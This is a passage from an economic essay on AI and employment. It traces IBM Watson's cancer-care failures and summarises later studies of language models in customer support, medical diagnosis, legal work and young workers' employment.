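One answer is that the test measures spending, not computing power. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee assumed, it grows about 600-fold in 14 years. Companies could therefore have spent a smaller share of GDP on computers and still had vastly more computing power. But prices also fell quickly in the 1980s and 1990s, and companies responded then by spending more, so cheaper chips alone do not explain why they stopped doing so. The starting point also matters,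 because 2000 was the peak of a bubble, and Autor himself attributed the drop to that bubble. From 1995 to 2014 the share was flat, which is much less dramatic than a drop but still not the surge that replacing professionals should have produced.

The test also covers only the years up to 2014. In mid-2013, according to MIT Technology Review, IBM was still preparing to sell Watson to call centers and testing it in medicine. Autor described Watson and similar systems as "prototypes rather than as mature products". His figures are strong evidence against the claim that machines were already replacing professionals in the 2000s. They are very little evidence against the forecast that machines would do so later, because companies do not spend several percent of GDP on prototypes. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had made both claims, but Watson is evidence only for the forecast.

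Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was more pessimistic about technology. In Autor's summary, Gordon argued in 2012 that the computer revolution had petered out and that its gains had been superficial and brief compared with those from earlier advances in transportation, power generation, communications and sanitation. Autor was not persuaded. He thought spending on a technology that had petered out should level off, whereas spending on computers had shot up in the late 1990s and then collapsed.

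Gordon had a stronger case on productivity, and by 2015 Brynjolfsson had conceded part of it. He told Bernstein and Raman that productivity growth had fallen back to its pre-1996 rate by the mid-2000s. He remained optimistic, mainly because GDP leaves out free services such as Wikipedia and because new technologies take time to raise productivity. American productivity had also grown slowly from 1906 to 1928, while businesses were first adopting electricity and the combustion engine, and then soared in later decades.

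That precedent is a fair reply to Gordon, but it weakens the case for the great decoupling. When a machine takes over a worker's job, output per remaining hour of work rises almost immediately. If the productivity gains had not yet arrived, machines had probably not yet replaced workers on a large scale. Brynjolfsson did not say how long the delay would last, so the productivity figures available in 2015 could not show whether he or Gordon was right.

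### Toronto and the invisible tracks

Autor also used one of Watson's mistakes to illustrate machine learning in general, which he found "uncannily accurate at times", usually so-so, and occasionally unfathomable. The last clue of Watson's first game, in the category "U.S. Cities", described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Watson answered Toronto. The correct answer was Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway.

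One clue adds nothing to the measure of Watson's accuracy, which was 88 percent when it buzzed in during that game. It was also an unlucky clue for a machine of this design. Watson could not stay silent, because every player has to respond in Final Jeopardy, but it had bet only $947. The kind of mistake is more telling, because a stumped person would still have guessed an American city. An employer can plan around a clerk who is weak on airports more easily than around errors that no clerk would make. Autor added that machine-learning programs could not explain their behavior to their programmers, which gave Polanyi's paradox an odd new twist.

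Autor's account of the Google car is more damaging to the 2011 argument, because Brynjolfsson and McAfee had used the car as their example of pattern recognition. The car compared what its sensors detected with maps that engineers had prepared by hand, showing every road, sign and signal. When it met an unexpected detour, or a police officer directing traffic, the human driver had to take over. Autor compared it to a train "running on invisible tracks". On this view, the engineers had made the road predictable enough that the car could drive with less judgment than a human driver needs.

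Much the same is true of the *Jeopardy!* match, where Watson received the clues as text. Still, an employer may not care how a machine avoids the need for judgment. Frey and Osborne knew about the maps and counted them as progress, because a car that stores the whole road network has a much easier problem to solve. If trucks that rely on such maps can deliver goods, truck drivers lose work whether or not the trucks understand traffic. Autor's point is more useful as a warning against assuming that a machine that succeeds in a prepared environment will succeed elsewhere.

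Levy and Murnane replied in 2013 with "Dancing with Robots", a paper for the Washington think tank Third Way. They expected human work to center on solving unstructured problems, working with new information, and nonroutine manual tasks. Working with new information covers much of what they had called complex communication in 2004. Answering a quiz clue falls outside that category because the answer is already in a stored text, so their revised scheme could accommodate Watson's win fairly easily. The scheme might have been more convincing if they had drawn that boundary before the match.

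### Why tellers survived the cash machine

Autor thought that Brynjolfsson and McAfee's side of the debate paid too little attention to the work that remains after a machine takes over part of a job. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), he gave the example of bank tellers, whose routine work computers were expected to take over. The number of cash machines in the United States quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, to about 400,000. The number of tellers nevertheless rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, although tellers made up a smaller share of all jobs.

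With ATMs, each branch needed over a third fewer tellers, but cheaper branches encouraged banks to open more of them, and the number in cities grew by more than 40 percent. The two changes roughly offset each other in total teller jobs. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards. The growth in branches was partly due to deregulation, which allowed banks to open more of them, so the case is weaker evidence about the effects of automation than it seems.

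The argument applies beyond banks. Suppose a product requires ten steps, all of which must go right, and each succeeds 90 percent of the time. The whole process then works about 35 percent of the time. Training the worker on one step to succeed 99 percent of the time adds 3.5 percentage points. If machines make the other nine steps perfect, the same training adds 9 points, so the worker's skill is more than twice as valuable. Economists call this the O-ring model, after the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

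Autor acknowledged that some workers lose out. A laborer who can use a shovel but not an excavator is worse off, and if many people can do the step that is not automated, competition among them keeps wages down. He expected many mid-level jobs, such as medical technician, to survive because they combine technical tasks with human contact, and employers cannot separate the two without losing quality.

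This argument holds only if people still do some step better than machines. Autor expected many such steps to remain because the obstacles to automating judgment and common sense were still "immense". Brynjolfsson and McAfee agreed that people were still ahead for now, as McAfee told Bernstein and Raman. They disagreed with Autor mainly about how long that lead would last, which the O-ring model cannot predict. If a machine learns the tenth step too, the worker no longer contributes anything to the product, however valuable that work had been.

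## Watson at work and the language models that followed, 2011 to 2026

The day after the match, IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. David Ferrucci, who had led the project, warned his business colleagues to be careful what they promised. He explained that his team had built Watson to find word patterns and predict the answers to quiz clues, and that it might well fail a second-grade reading test. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) quotes Ferrucci as saying that nobody acted on this because "it wasn't the marketing message."

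Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recommended starting with small problems, such as predicting which patients would react badly to a particular drug, but management chose cancer treatment.

### Two cancer projects

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use Watson at the bedside to read a patient's records and the research literature, then recommend a treatment. The hospital and IBM announced the project in October 2013, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*, and the hospital abandoned it in 2016. It had spent $62.1 million by then, according to an audit described in The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017).

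That sum is a poor measure of Watson's faults, because the auditors were examining purchasing rules, which MD Anderson had skirted, and much of the money went to outside consultants. The hospital also changed its electronic records system partway through, and Watson could not read data from the new one. But Lynda Chin, who ran the project, described problems that better purchasing would not have solved. Medical records are full of abbreviations, errors and shorthand, and her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to interpret them. There were also too few patients for Watson to learn from. Even 10,000 people with lung cancer, she said, is "still not a very big number".

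IBM developed its main cancer product, Watson for Oncology, separately, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The medical news site STAT investigated it in 2017, in an article that Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had supplied the program's recommendations, although IBM's marketing suggested that they came from millions of articles and patient cases. The program searched the literature for studies to show alongside the doctors' advice.

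This made the product slow to extend and hard to keep up to date. IBM and the hospital needed nearly six years to cover seven types of cancer. At a Florida hospital, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patient details, and in the case that STAT's reporters watched, Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen the doctors had already picked. IBM replied that the product saved time and helped patients get good care, and many doctors in India and Southeast Asia agreed. Spreading a leading hospital's practices to places with few specialists may well be worth paying for, but it distributes human expertise and gives little support to the idea that a machine had acquired expertise of its own.

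IBM had shelved Watson for Oncology by 2021, after spending more than $4 billion on companies with medical data. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Bloomberg put the price at more than $1 billion.

### Why quiz skill did not transfer

IBM's engineers had tuned Watson on old *Jeopardy!* clues, each with an answer the show had already ruled correct, but cancer treatment has no such answer key. STAT's reporters sat in on a session where three oncologists and five IBM engineers discussed bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. Surgery seldom cured these patients, and the evidence for the alternatives was thin. The doctors still had to choose a color for each option, because the software displayed them all in green, orange or red.

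IBM trained Watson on doctors' treatment preferences. It could in principle have trained Watson to pick the treatments after which similar patients lived longest, but survival data take years to collect and never show how the same patient would have done on a different treatment. When other hospitals compared Watson's advice with their own doctors' choices, agreement ranged from about 33 percent in an unpublished Danish study to 96 percent for some cancers elsewhere. Neither number is comparable to Watson's 85 percent accuracy on quiz clues, since two oncologists who disagree may both have good reasons.

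The material was also much messier than quiz clues. At the University of North Carolina, another partner, IBM's staff struggled with gaps in the genetic data, while the oncologists, who had seen the match, expected an answer machine. Norman Sharpless, who ran the cancer center, told Lohr that the two sides "talked past each other for about a year". They eventually found that Watson was suited to searching thousands of papers for mentions of a patient's gene mutations, a task fairly close to what it had done on television. The search sometimes turned up a treatment the doctors had missed. IBM could not turn this search into a successful product and dropped it at the end of 2020.

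### Watson in customer service

IBM had better results with Watson Assistant, which businesses, including the large insurer Anthem, use to automate answers to customers' questions. In 2021 IBM counted 40,000 customers for all its Watson products, more than double the number four years earlier. They used the products 140 million times a month, up from about 10 million two years before. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence compared several companies' language tools for Lohr's article and found that Watson's did as well as Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's, and sometimes better.

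Brynjolfsson was right to list call centers among Watson's uses, although "Watson" had by then become a brand name for a set of software tools. It is harder to say how much work they replaced. IBM's figures come to about 115 uses per customer per day, which is modest for a large company, and IBM did not report Watson's financial results.

### How language models differ from Watson

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a passage. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, often billions of them, to make the actual next fragment more likely. After many such adjustments, the network can continue almost any text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its replies.

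IBM's engineers had to write Watson's scoring programs, including separate ones to check dates and detect rhymes. A language model learns such skills in training. Watson had to find or assemble a short answer from stored text, but a language model composes its reply piece by piece, so it can write a letter or hold a conversation. It can also write fluent sentences that are false. Many developers now let their models search documents before answering, as Watson did.

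The most important change for employment is that one model can do many jobs. IBM spent years preparing Watson for one quiz show, but a company can often start a language model on a new task by describing it in ordinary English.

### Support agents with an assistant

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,179 customer support agents at a large software company while it introduced an assistant based on a language model. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and agents could use or ignore them. Agents got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had the assistant with those still waiting for it.

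Access to the assistant raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 14 percent on average. Novice and low-skilled agents gained 34 percent, and the most skilled gained almost nothing. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The researchers think the model had learned from past chats how the best agents work and passed this on to beginners. If so, it got around Polanyi's paradox without solving it, since the best agents never had to explain what they knew.

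The study covered a single company and measured output, not employment. Workers who solve 14 percent more problems per hour need about 12 percent fewer hours to solve the same number, so the company might cut staff or offer more support. The result fits the books' warnings less well than their advice to work with machines, but it also gives an employer less reason to pay for experience.

### Diagnosis in simulated cases

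Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors working on a case together. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical exam, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as the results arrive.

Microsoft's researchers published their results in *Science* in October 2026. Park (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that the system was right on 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right on 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches, and on 22 percent without them. On cases from American emergency rooms, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

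In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's general-purpose model o3 reached 78.6 percent accuracy by itself, with tests that would have cost $7,850. Microsoft's system reached 79.9 percent for $2,397. At that setting, the simulated panel saved a lot of money but added little accuracy. Most of the ability came from o3, which, unlike Watson for Oncology, was not built specifically for medicine.

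The comparison puts doctors at a disadvantage they would not have in a hospital. The physicians were generalists, and Park cites TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. The cases also have an expected diagnosis to score against, as quiz clues do, so the test avoids the problem that made Watson for Oncology fail. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft called its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence*, but after IBM's experience it seems wise to wait for the study with real patients that Microsoft is undertaking with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

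Brynjolfsson had expected "Dr. Watson" to have a bigger effect by the early 2020s. Machines did become good at diagnosis, as he predicted, but later than he expected and through a different technology.

### Lawyers and paralegals

The books' most exact figure was for searching documents for lawsuits, where one lawyer could do the work of 500. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 728,000 lawyers in 2010 and 859,000 in 2023, an increase of 18 percent. The number of paralegals and legal assistants, who do more of the routine work, rose 43 percent, from about 256,000 to 366,000. Frey and Osborne had not included paralegals among the legal jobs at low risk of automation.

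Document search may still have become far cheaper. Lawsuits now involve many more electronic files, and lawyers may search more of them because searching is cheaper, much as banks opened more branches when branches became cheaper to run. Legal employment might also have grown faster without the software. But as a forecast of job losses, the factor of 500 would have been badly wrong for at least twelve years. The figures cover only the first year or so of widespread language model use, so they are weak evidence of how those models will affect legal work.

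### Young workers in the payroll data

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for effects of language models on overall employment. They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They found no evidence of economy-wide displacement.

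Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed jobs ended up with about 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). About half of this gap is due to growth in the less exposed jobs, and total employment at that age fell by only about 2 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people for exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them.

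Earlier versions of the paper emphasized declines of 13 percent, using data to July 2025, and 16 percent, using data to September 2025. Those figures are not directly comparable with the current figure of 19 percent, because they came from regressions that adjust for shocks affecting a whole firm. On the current measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has since widened by four percentage points.

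The regressions that adjust for such shocks have become less convincing. In August 2025 they showed a fall of about 11 percent for young workers in the most exposed fifth. The newer data, which match job titles to occupations better, show a fall of about 5 percent under the same rules for selecting firms, and that could easily be chance. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up.

#### Interest rates, overhiring and education

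The US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so higher borrowing costs could have caused some of the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, again for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Adjustment | Relative fall in employment |
|---|---|
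| None | 17.9% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8% |
| Remote work | 15.2% |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1% |
| All three | 8.0% |

Accounting for interest rates hardly changes the estimate. The authors add that industries sensitive to interest rates tend not to be the ones exposed to AI. Construction, for example, is sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. Their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

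Another explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then corrected the mistake. The gap remains when the authors leave out technology firms or computer occupations. They also point out that young workers in exposed jobs had already lost their pandemic gains by November 2022. A correction should have ended around then, but the decline continued for more than three years.

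Education is the hardest alternative explanation to dismiss. Jobs exposed to AI tend to employ graduates, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. Adjusting for education cuts the estimate roughly in half, and with all three adjustments the remaining 8 percent is not statistically significant. But language models are especially good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. The authors treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as a range.

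The gap is also much smaller in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, at 2.2 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The survey's figure could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources closely match, with gaps of more than 20 points in both. A gap therefore looks real in office work, but it would be rash to apply the 19 percent figure to the whole country.

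The best evidence that AI is involved in the fall in young people's employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate uses that do a task for someone from uses that help a person do it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where a lot of the use was doing tasks for people. Use that helped people do tasks was associated with modest employment growth for workers over 40, but had no clear relationship with employment among the young. This partly supports the advice to work alongside machines, but mainly for people who already have a career.

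The study also used a language model to rate jobs by how much they depend on textbook knowledge and how much on experience. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that depend more on textbook knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in jobs that depend more on experience. Polanyi's distinction seems to still apply in a new form, although the result for young workers is no longer significant after adjusting for education.

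### What Brynjolfsson and McAfee say now

Brynjolfsson has become more careful about causes. In 2013 he was confident that technology was behind America's stalled job growth. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have much better data in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, but they call their results descriptive and decline to say how much of the gap AI caused. They write in their summary that they do not know whether the patterns will "accelerate, stabilize, or reverse".

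Brynjolfsson still expects large productivity gains, and has explained in more detail why they arrive late. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that a general purpose technology requires a lot of spending that official statistics miss, such as redesigning processes and training staff. If a company moves 10 of its 100 workers from production to reorganizing the business, it pays for the same hours but produces about 10 percent less. Its productivity appears to fall, even though the reorganization is a valuable investment. When the reorganization later raises output, measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

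In "Generally Faster", a 2024 report for Google, McAfee argued that generative AI would spread more quickly than earlier general purpose technologies because people can use it on devices they already own and instruct it in ordinary language. That is plausible for individual workers, but these advantages do not make it much easier for a hospital to reorganize its records.

The J-curve is a reasonable explanation of a delay, but without a deadline people can use it to excuse almost any disappointing figure. Brynjolfsson has set a deadline in a public bet with Robert Gordon, the economist who thought the computer revolution had petered out. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in American private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029.
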